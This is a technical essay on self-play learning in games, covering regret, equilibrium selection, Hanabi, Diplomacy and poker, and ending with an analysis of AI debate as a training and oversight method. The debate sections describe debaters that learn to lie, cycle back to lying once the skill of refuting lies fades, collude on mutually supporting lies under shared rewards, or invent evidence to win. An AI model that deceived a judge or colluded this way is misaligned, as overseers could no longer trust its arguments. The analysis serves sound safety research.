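Even in a two-by-two game, players' average strategies can converge while the players never coordinate. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a game in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same side. If both go left, the row player earns 1 and the column player √2, and if both go right, these payoffs swap. If they start on different sides under fictitious play, they always switch at the same time, so they never choose the same side. Their average strategies converge to a mixed Nash equilibrium at which they would earn about 0.59 each on average if they randomized independently, yet both earn zero in every round. Their regret stays high, which shows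 that fictitious play doesn't guarantee low regret outside zero-sum games.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Ordinary regret compares a player's results with those of always playing one fixed move. Swap regret allows finer changes, such as replacing every rock with paper and every paper with scissors while leaving scissors alone. It is the most the player could have gained by applying one such rule to all past rounds.

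If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, the joint pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves from the pattern and tells each player only their own move, as a traffic light does at a junction, and nobody gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by deciding to ignore the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit low-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria, although low ordinary regret guarantees only coarse ones.

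Because of this difference, a correlated equilibrium excludes the worst patterns. It never recommends a strictly dominated strategy, since a player told to choose A− would gain 0.4 by choosing A, and it rules out the cycling in Shapley's game. Over the 641 rounds, the row player chose 1 in 76 rounds, and the column player chose 1 in 30 of those and 2 in the other 46, so replacing every 1 with a 2 would have gained the row player 16 points. Replacing every 2 with a 3 would have gained 35 points, and replacing every 3 with a 1 would have gained 76. The row player's swap regret is therefore 127, compared with an ordinary regret of 6.

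Shapley's game has a correlated equilibrium that beats the Nash equilibrium for both players. The mediator picks one of the six scoring cells with equal probability. A row player told to choose 1 knows that the column player is equally likely to choose 1 or 2, so switching gains nothing. The same is true for every other recommendation. Each player earns 1/2 per round, compared with 1/3 when they draw separately from the uniform mixture without the mediator.

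Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to keep swap regret low. For a player with N moves, it works as follows:

1. Run N copies of a low-regret rule such as multiplicative weights, one for each move. The copy for rock learns what to play in place of rock.
2. In each round, choose a mixed strategy that stays the same when each copy replaces its own move with its recommended mixture.
3. Credit each copy with a share of the round's payoffs equal to the probability of its move.

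The player's swap regret is then the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets. But with N moves and T rounds, the bound on swap regret grows like √(NT log N), compared with √(T log N) for ordinary regret. With a million moves, it takes on the order of a billion rounds to bring the swap regret bound down to 0.1 per round.

In 2023, two groups removed most of this burden with methods that, for any fixed target, need a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log N. These methods run several ordinary learners side by side, some updating often and others only after long blocks of rounds, and play the average of their strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the computation in each round still grows with N. The methods therefore can't be used when each move is a sentence, because there are too many sentences to list.

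Other work has made learning faster when all the players use the same rule. Their strategies then change gradually, which makes the next round's payoffs easier to predict. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives a rule that keeps each player's ordinary regret below a fixed limit however long play continues. With two players and three moves each, the limit is about 420, which is lower than the multiplicative weights bound after roughly 320,000 rounds. The result concerns ordinary regret, so it speeds up convergence to coarse correlated equilibria but not to correlated equilibria.

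Chen and colleagues handle games with too many moves to list by assuming an oracle that finds the most profitable change to a player's past moves. Their method keeps both ordinary regret and internal regret low. Internal regret considers only replacing one move with one other, and keeping it low also leads to correlated equilibria. With the oracle, the computation no longer grows with N. They suggest that a language model could serve as the oracle. The guarantee would then depend on how reliably the model finds the best change.

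## With several equilibria or more than two players, where does self-play end up?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, self-play may still reach a Nash equilibrium, especially when the players' interests mostly agree. But these games can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Training may reach one that is bad for everyone, or one whose strategies are useless with a partner who has learned a different equilibrium. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium players reach.

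### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without talking, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, while a hare is always worth 3. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 75%. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag 75% of the time, but any small change pushes learners away from it.

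Suppose an agent learns by multiplicative weights against a copy of itself, and p is its current probability of choosing stag. Each round multiplies its odds of choosing stag by e^(η(4p − 3)), so the odds fall whenever p is below 75%. With η = 0.1, an agent that starts at 80% passes 99% after about 50 rounds, and one that starts at 70% falls below 1% after about 40. An untrained agent that picks evenly starts at 50%, so it ends up hunting hare. If a developer draws the starting probability uniformly at random, three runs in four end with the agent hunting hare.

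Each player earns 1 less at hare than at the other equilibrium. A run that ends at hare still looks successful, because the strategies settle and both regret per round and exploitability go to zero.

The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that every player earns more there. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two moves means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either move. Against that partner, hunting hare earns 3 and hunting stag earns 2 on average. The stag hunt is also a potential game, so players who take turns switching to a better move must eventually stop. But the potential is 0 when both hunt hare, −3 when one hunts stag and −2 when both do, so it is highest at the equilibrium where both players earn less.

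The remedies for cycling don't address this problem. A pull towards the uniform strategy can even make it worse, because it moves the agent towards 50%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Partners who learned different equilibria

Suppose one training run ends at stag and another at hare, and a developer pairs an agent from each. Each agent plays its half of an equilibrium, but the stag hunter earns 0. The stag hunter could gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the pair's exploitability, the sum of these gains, is 4. In a two-player zero-sum game, the pair would also be in equilibrium, because equilibria there are interchangeable.

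The problem remains even when all the good equilibria give the same reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent and its copy soon settle on one of the nine and earn the full point. But two agents from separate runs will usually have settled on different levers. They match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but agents trained by self-play never choose it because it earns slightly less in training.

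### Why a third player removes the guarantee

The same trouble can arise in zero-sum games with more than two players. Any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is −(u₁ + u₂). John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this device in 1944. In the stag hunt, the third player loses 8 when both hunters hunt stag, 6 when both hunt hare and 3 when they differ. The hunters' incentives are unchanged, so the equilibria and the 75% threshold are too.

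Every difficulty of two-player general-sum games therefore also occurs in three-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play still cycles in Shapley's game, and finding an equilibrium is at least as hard.

The proof that low regret means low exploitability now fails at a different step. When payoffs sum to zero, the players' totals still cancel, but the proof also assumes that a fixed strategy earns the same on average against each round's opponents as against their average strategies. That is true with one opponent but can fail with two, because their moves may be correlated. For example, a third player added to Shapley's game loses more to the other two players' correlated moves than to independent draws from their average strategies.

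### Securing an equal share

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a player can do the same in a symmetric n-player game, which means getting an average payoff of at least 1/n of the total.

The main example is a vote among three players, who each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 point each and the odd one out loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. An agent that has learned to choose 0 will lose 1 point per game against two opponents who have learned to choose 1. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because an agent that flips a coin still loses 1/2 point per game on average against two opponents who always choose 0. Any other mixture loses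 more if both opponents always pick its less likely choice.

Ge and colleagues show that two conditions are needed to guarantee an equal share in every such game:

1. All the opponents use the same strategy.
2. The opponents can't change their strategy arbitrarily fast, and the learner adapts to what they do.

If either condition fails, there are games in which no learner can secure an equal share. The conditions are less restrictive than they sound, because on a gaming site with many users, facing a few random opponents is almost the same as facing several copies of the average user, and one newcomer barely changes that average. But the second condition rules out self-play from scratch, which trains an agent without information about its opponents.

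Ge and colleagues fixed the opponents' strategy and compared self-play with multiplicative weights trained directly against the opponents. Self-play started either from scratch or from a copy of the opponents' strategy, in some runs with a penalty for moving away from that strategy. In the voting game, the opponents chose 1 with a probability of 51%. The self-play versions settled on 0, the wrong answer, in 42% to 52% of runs, while direct training always settled on 1, the right one. The stakes were tiny, about 0.01 points per game either way.

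The stakes were higher in a 30-player game with three moves, A, B and C. If more than 20% of players choose A, then B is the best move and C the worst. Otherwise C is best and A is worst. About 40% of the opponents' moves were A, so B was the best move. But in self-play the copies move from A to B together. Once A becomes rare, C is the best move, and they all switch to it. Every self-play version ended at C and lost an average of 12.67 points per game against the real opponents, who still played A often enough to make C the worst move. Direct training found B and earned 1 point.

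Ge and colleagues built these games to make self-play fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary games. The comparison also favours direct training, which needs access to the opponents. Even the strategies it produced were easy to exploit once the opponents could change theirs.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other the colours and ranks of cards, and try to play the cards in order for a perfect score of 25. Partners do better if they agree on extra meanings for hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that a pair might learn that hinting "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This convention works well in self-play, but a stranger wouldn't know it.

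Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 in cross-play, when they were paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner acted on it as "play your second card".

Other-play, the proposed remedy, uses the symmetries of the game. In Hanabi, renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so other-play gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours at the start of each training game. A convention that "blue" means "play your leftmost card" no longer works, because one player's blue may be the other's red. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so the agent earns only 1/9 on average from pulling one of them and learns to pull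 the tenth.

| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable. On its own, it helped even more than other-play, perhaps because it encouraged agents to act on the literal meaning of hints. All four methods scored nearly the same with their training partners, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one based on those scores alone.

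Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier work. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so good cross-play within one design doesn't guarantee good play with people. Since the two agents came from different projects, other-play may not account for the whole gap.

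Other-play needs someone to specify the symmetries, and it can't remove conventions that respect them. For example, one agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with other-play tend to settle on hinting a card's rank to tell the partner to play it. Training a population of agents, which helps against cycling, did not produce good cross-play in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

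### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about conquering Europe. Seven players move at the same time, and a unit's move often succeeds only if another unit supports that exact move. Most games depend on temporary alliances, which players in the "no-press" version must form through their moves because they can't talk.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. They first used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is constant-sum. DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78% and won all 13 of its games as Austria. But an opponent trained to exploit DORA won about 86% of games against its best version, so DORA's superhuman play was not close to an equilibrium.

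They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by putting one agent at a table with six copies of another. The scores at a table add up to 100%, so the game is still constant-sum, and equally strong agents would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started" agent was trained much like DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept using one of those networks to suggest moves during training.

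| One agent | Against six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly when playing among copies of the other. Differences in skill can't explain this, because then the stronger run would have done well. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run found its own equilibrium. If two allies must agree on which of them attacks and which supports, either arrangement can be stable, but a newcomer who expects the other arrangement will fail. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how far the seven-player strategies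 were from equilibrium.

Human data gave the agent a starting point near the conventions its later opponents used. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that a penalty for moving away from a model of human play can make an agent stronger and more human-like than imitation alone. The same kind of penalty damps cycling in zero-sum games, but here the choice of reference strategy also helps determine which equilibrium self-play reaches.

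### Language models

Conversation can produce private conventions too. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which agents that learned to communicate by self-play invented codes that people couldn't interpret. Even models that started from ordinary language drifted away from it. The paper trains language models by self-play on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation task, with objectives that range from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. The task stays the same, so whether the zero-sum guarantee could apply depends on how the developer scores the conversation.

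Equilibrium selection also matters for language models that nobody has trained on the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models from 2024 play 50-round games against copies of themselves and against each other. When asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time. The larger models also cooperated with one another, but any pairing of a larger model with Llama-3-8B collapsed into mutual defection, which testing the larger model only against itself would not have revealed.

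The models' choices depended heavily on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", cooperation among the larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In another game, the players wanted to attend the same event, but player A preferred the opera and player B preferred football. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the opera, regardless of which model was player A. The opera was also listed first, which may be why they chose it.

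These labels help models from different developers coordinate because the models have learned similar associations from human text. But the equilibrium the labels point to may not be fair or good for the players, and a change in wording can remove the cue that leads them to it.

### Six-player poker

Self-play can work well with more than two players. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a program that learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em from scratch by self-play and beat professional players. It did so without the convergence guarantee that self-play has in two-player poker.

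MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation based on polymatrix games, in which each pair of players plays a separate two-player game. Each player chooses one strategy to use in all of their games and receives the sum of the payoffs. A polymatrix game is constant-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

This structure makes the step that fails with three players work again. Each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent, so correlation between the opponents doesn't affect the player's expected payoff. So if all the players have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, as in a two-player zero-sum game.

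The majority vote can't be a polymatrix game. If a player's payoff were a sum of separate payoffs from the two opponents, the payoffs for agreeing with both and for agreeing with neither would have the same total as the payoffs for agreeing with only the first and for agreeing with only the second. In the majority vote, the first total is 0 − 1 = −1 and the second is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Even in a constant-sum polymatrix game, a player can still be vulnerable to opponents it didn't train against. MacQueen and Wright give an example with two raiders and a farmer. The farmer can relax or stand guard, and each raider attacks either the farmer or the other raider. A successful attack takes 1 point from the victim. An attack on the farmer fails if the farmer is standing guard, and if the raiders attack each other, neither gains or loses points.

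Suppose the raiders attack each other while the farmer relaxes, so everyone earns 0. If only one raider switched to attacking the farmer, that raider would win 1 point but lose 1 to the other raider. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if both raiders switch, the farmer loses 2, so the farmer's strategy is safe only while the raiders attack each other.

The missing condition is subgame stability. It requires that when all the players are at an equilibrium of the whole game, each pair is also close to an equilibrium of its own two-player game. The game between the raiders and the farmer doesn't meet this condition, because each raider would do better against the farmer by attacking.

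### How close is close enough?

Few real games split exactly into pairs, so MacQueen and Wright also prove an approximate version. For a game with n players, it has two conditions:

1. There is a constant-sum polymatrix game in which every player's payoff, for every combination of moves, is within δ of the payoff in the real game.
2. In that polymatrix game, whenever no player could gain more than 2nδ by switching alone, no player could gain more than γ in any of the two-player games by switching there.

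Suppose the players' regret per round has gone to zero, and each player then uses the average strategy from training. If the other players switch to any other strategies, chosen independently, a player's payoff falls by at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In each two-player game, a strategy within γ of equilibrium can lose at most γ to a new opponent. Across n − 1 opponents, the loss is at most (n − 1)γ, and moving between the real game and the polymatrix game adds at most 2δ.

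MacQueen and Wright call the largest such fall in payoff a strategy's vulnerability. Low vulnerability doesn't mean high payoffs. In the stag hunt, always hunting hare has a vulnerability of 0 and always hunting stag has a vulnerability of 4.

Another version of the theorem requires the conditions to hold only for strategies that self-play produces. This version covers more games, because learning often avoids the parts of a game that don't split into pairs. But its guarantee applies only against opponents who also learned by self-play with the algorithms considered.

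They tested this version on a three-player form of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They ran CFR+ 900 times and searched for a polymatrix game that matched the resulting strategies. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the largest losses they found when they mixed players from different runs. In a tiny version of Hanabi, where the most a player can earn is 1, δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0. The bound was therefore about 1, and mismatched players lost about that much.

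MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into games between pairs of players, but the full game is too large to check. The Leduc result is also weak evidence about opponents who learned in some other way, because all 900 runs used the same algorithm and differed only in small random changes to its starting point.

### Aligning a model with many users

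*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) describes a game for training language models whose guarantee depends directly on the number of players. It starts from Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method in which two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its answer. This two-player game is constant-sum. Self-play can find an equilibrium, and some learning rules have last-iterate guarantees.

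The equilibrium may serve only the majority. If 51% of users prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, the model always gives A. Offering users several answers to choose from doesn't help, because all of them will be A.

Cai and Zheng therefore consider a model that offers k answers and lets each user pick a favourite. They define a game with k + 1 players, each of whom gives one answer and is paid the probability that a user prefers it to all k others. If all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, by symmetry. At a symmetric equilibrium, no player can exceed this rate by switching policies. So for any single rival answer, the probability that a user likes at least one of k answers drawn from the equilibrium policy as much or more is at least k/(k + 1). With three answers this is 75%, and no method can guarantee more in general.

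With k = 1, this is the two-player game that self-play can solve. For larger k, Cai and Zheng note that there is no general proof that low-regret self-play reaches an equilibrium. They recover part of the guarantee in three ways:

- If gradient-based self-play settles, it settles at a symmetric equilibrium. This leaves open whether it settles.
- If self-play has low regret, the developer can save every version of the model, pick one at random for each prompt and draw all k answers from it. These answers meet the k/(k + 1) target, less the regret per round. The argument doesn't need an equilibrium. Each version wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k copies of itself, and low regret means that no fixed answer would have done much better.
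- The developer can replace the game with a two-player zero-sum one. One player chooses a policy that supplies k answers, and the other chooses a policy that supplies a single rival answer. For a broad class of user preferences, there are learning rules whose latest policy converges to a solution, and that solution meets the same k/(k + 1) target.

The developer can reach the target with two players instead of k + 1, because the target concerns only how the model's answers compare with a rival's. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested any of these methods on a language model.

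## Is AI debate a two-player zero-sum game when models are trained on it?

AI debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, is constant-sum, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games apply to it. But those guarantees mostly concern the average of the strategies played during training, and the current strategies can still cycle. Real training setups also add penalties and could add shared rewards or extra players. Some of these changes remove the guarantees.

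### What the 2018 paper claimed

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that self-play can find honest equilibria and that training will be stable around them. Later theory has kept the same framing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a two-player zero-sum game and counts a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

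Irving and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues repeated that they had no theoretical guarantees about its performance. For average strategies in zero-sum games such a theory did exist, going back to Robinson's 1951 proof. But their doubt is justified for the latest version of a model. They feared a cycle like this:

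1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once nobody lies, they forget how to point out lies.
3. One debater goes back to lying and wins for a while.

### A worked example of forgetting

The following game is an illustration with invented payoffs. Each debater is either honest and able to refute lies, honest but unable to refute them, or a liar. Payoffs are the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and the table gives the row player's:

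| | Able | Liar | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Able** | 0 | 1 | −c |
| **Liar** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unable** | c | −1 | 0 |

The small number c is the disadvantage of keeping the skill. A debater that uses some of its words or network capacity to look for lies may present its own case slightly less well. With c = 0.1, a debater without the skill wins 55% of its debates against one with it when both are honest.

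Suppose the opponent is able, lying or unable with probabilities a, l and u. Then, on average:

- an able debater earns l − cu,
- a liar earns u − a,
- an unable debater earns ca − l.

At equilibrium all three are zero, so u = a and l = ca. The probabilities add up to one, which gives a = u = 1/(2 + c) and

l = c/(2 + c).

With c = 0.1, each debater at equilibrium lies 4.8% of the time and can refute lies only 47.6% of the time. Some lying remains even though the payoffs are exactly zero-sum, because without lies the skill of refuting them would not be worth the penalty c. Lying disappears from the equilibrium only if c = 0.

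The simple self-play loop does much worse. The best response to a debater who can refute lies is to drop that skill. The best response to a debater without the skill is to lie, and the best response to a liar is to be able to refute lies. The loop therefore repeats the three steps that Irving and colleagues feared. A third of all the debater versions it produces are liars, and two debaters who both use the loop's average strategy have an exploitability of 0.6.

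Smaller steps don't stop the cycle. Suppose a debater learns by multiplicative weights in continuous time against a copy of itself, starting with probabilities of 90% for able and 5% for each of the others. Its strategy circles the equilibrium, as the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues predicts. In the long run it lies 4.8% of the time on average, but its probability of lying swings between about two in a billion and 63%. The skill fades slowly because the debater gains so little by dropping it. Once most of the skill has gone, lying can spread about ten times as fast as the skill faded. A developer who tested the debater when its probability of lying was near the minimum would find no lies.

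Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of opponents from earlier in the run, though they note that this isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. In the example, a pool would retain some opponents that lie, so the skill of refuting lies would stay useful. A pull towards the uniform mixture would also stop the cycle, but it would add some lying because lying makes up a third of that mixture. When the strength of the pull in magnetic mirror descent is α = 0.1, the debater settles at lying 6.7% of the time.

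Another remedy is to change the debate's rules so that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes rules with a guarantee of this kind. These rules would rule out the cycle only if keeping the refuting skill had no downside in training, or if they rewarded the skill enough to make up for the downside.

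### A game with too many moves to list

A real debate has far more than three strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen et al.) treats debate as a repeated game in which every possible reply is a move. If a reply consists of 1,000 binary choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves. With payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights would need only about 14 million rounds to reduce the average strategies' exploitability to 0.01, but no computer could store a weight for each move.

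This is why they rely on an oracle to find the best reply. Earlier work had shown that, in general, an exact oracle isn't enough for an efficient algorithm to achieve low regret, but a "smooth" oracle is. A smooth oracle adds random noise to each move's past payoff before choosing the best move. Choosing the best move without the noise is fictitious play.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading-comprehension questions before a GPT-3.5 judge. Adding noise to the scores the debaters saw, and randomness to their wording, raised the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence about training, because the sample was small and the models only read the scores in their prompts. Chen and colleagues treat debate mainly as zero-sum and leave general-sum language games to future work.

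### Penalties for length and format

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a language model on debates about maths problems. The model plays both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker judge model, frozen during training, then votes eight times. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − r.

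This part of the reward is constant-sum, so a model that plays both roles can't raise its total by colluding with itself. But the two debaters' full rewards don't always add up to one. Kenton and colleagues penalized Bob for exceeding a word limit, because he otherwise won almost every debate with long critiques. And a debater whose hidden reasoning is in the wrong format gets −1 instead of its usual reward.

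A penalty that depends only on a player's own strategy doesn't break the guarantees. Let z(x, y) be Alice's share of the votes when she uses strategy x and Bob uses y, and let their penalties be a(x) and b(y). Alice earns z(x, y) − a(x) and Bob earns 1 − z(x, y) − b(y). If we give Alice a bonus of b(y) and Bob a bonus of a(x), their payoffs always add up to one. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so their best responses and regret stay the same. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game, and low regret still brings the average strategies close to an equilibrium.

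The forgetting example behaves this way. Suppose the refuting skill doesn't affect the result when both debaters are honest, but any debater who has it takes a penalty of 0.1. The payoffs are no longer zero-sum, yet the equilibrium barely changes. In the new equilibrium, each debater is able 50% of the time, unable 45% and a liar 5%.

The format penalty shouldn't cause trouble either. Bad formatting earns −1 whatever the other debater does, while a correctly formatted reply within the word limit earns at least 0. Bad formatting is therefore strictly dominated, and common learning rules eliminate it.

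The word limit is different because Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes his critique. His strategy is a rule for replying to every possible solution, so the length of his critique depends on both his rule and her solution. The correction above would have to give Alice a bonus equal to Bob's penalty, and she could change that bonus by writing a different solution.

In the next example, also invented, Alice writes a short or a long solution, and Bob checks one step or every step. Checking every step of a long solution takes him over the word limit and costs him 0.4. Alice's reward comes first:

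| | Bob checks one step | Bob checks every step |
|---|---|---|
| **Short solution** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Long solution** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Without the penalty, Bob would earn 0.6 in the last cell, so he would always check every step, and Alice would do best to write a short solution. With the penalty, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but there is also a second, in which Alice writes a long solution and Bob checks only one step. Any penalty above 0.3 creates this second equilibrium. Self-play could end at either, so the word limit introduces an equilibrium selection problem. Kenton and colleagues also note that a limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

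### Rewarding both debaters

Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which they considered because training debaters to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. A trainer has no independent definition of honesty, so the reward would go to debaters who seem honest, and they could collude by telling lies that fit together. Debate relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other's lies.

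Even a small bonus for both being believed can stop debaters from exposing each other's subtle lies. Suppose each debater's reward is its chance of winning, plus a bonus β if the judge believes both. Two evenly matched debaters whose lies support each other get 0.5 + β each. A debater that exposes the other's lie loses the bonus and wins with probability s, so it gains by exposing the lie only if s is above 0.5 + β. If the lie is easy to refute and s is close to 1, it takes a bonus of about 0.5 to protect it. A bonus of 0.1 is enough when s is 0.6, as it might be for a subtle lie that the judge is unlikely to catch without an opponent's help.

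Many consistent stories can be equilibria, like the levers in the coordination game, and nothing favors the true one over the others. Self-play may settle on a false story while the win rate stays steady and exploitability is zero.

*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (Vojtěch Kovařík, 2020) argues that even modest changes of this kind are likely to break debate. In its example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's answer that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose each side would otherwise win half the time, and the debater wins 55% of the time if it points out the flaw and the judge isn't confused.

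- If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win to each, speaking up earns 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. This is better than the 0.5 for staying silent.
- If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, speaking up earns only 0.495, and the debater does better to hide the flaw.

Draws therefore create no shared incentive if they are worth half a win. If they are worth more, two evenly matched debaters both gain by making the debate inconclusive, and if they are worth less, the debaters share an interest in avoiding confusion. However, small departures from half a win change only close decisions. In Kovařík's example, the debater speaks up as long as a draw is worth more than 0.05. His argument shows that shared rewards give debaters a reason to hide flaws, but how often they would act on it depends on the size of those rewards.

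Some changes to the payoffs keep the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, perhaps with a misleading claim. The judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the negative of that score. A debater would then have no reason to take a gamble that lowers their expected score.

### Do cooperating debaters do better?

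In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue against purely competitive debate. They asked pairs of language models to find errors in another model's answers, and told them to win, to reach a consensus, or to collaborate in finding the truth. Models told to win invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the better of their two models working alone. Models told to agree repeated each other, and strong ones abandoned correct judgements to match a weaker partner. Only the collaborating pairs scored higher on average than the better model alone.

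The consensus results support the warning about shared rewards, while the competitive results show that an adversarial setup doesn't ensure honest arguments. But these models followed instructions and did not learn from rewards. In the paper's theory, collaborating debaters get a higher reward for messages that carry more information about the true answer. A trainer who doesn't know the answer can't give that reward, and rewarding debaters for seeming collaborative would bring back the risk of collusion.

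*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule and must learn it from one verdict per question. The paper proves that for some problems, debaters with opposed goals can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters, which share the goal of making few mistakes, make only a fixed number. The debaters never find out which answers were mistakes, so this shared goal has to be part of the learning algorithm and can't be a reward that the trainer gives after each debate.

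### A judge that changes during training

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen. Irving and colleagues did the same in an early experiment where two debaters revealed a few pixels of an image to a judge, who had to name the digit shown. They explain that training the judge alongside the debaters would have been a poor test because it would have used the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without. However, they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, to save human time, and a developer might update that model during training.

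If the judge is also updated during training, each debate would still be constant-sum, but the payoffs would change between rounds. The proof that low regret means low exploitability assumes fixed payoffs. If a judge at first rewards long lists of citations and later learns to ignore them, the average strategy still includes arguments written for the earlier judge. If the judge's updates respond to what the debaters do, the judge is in effect a third player with its own objective. The players' average strategies may then keep cycling, as they do in Shapley's game.

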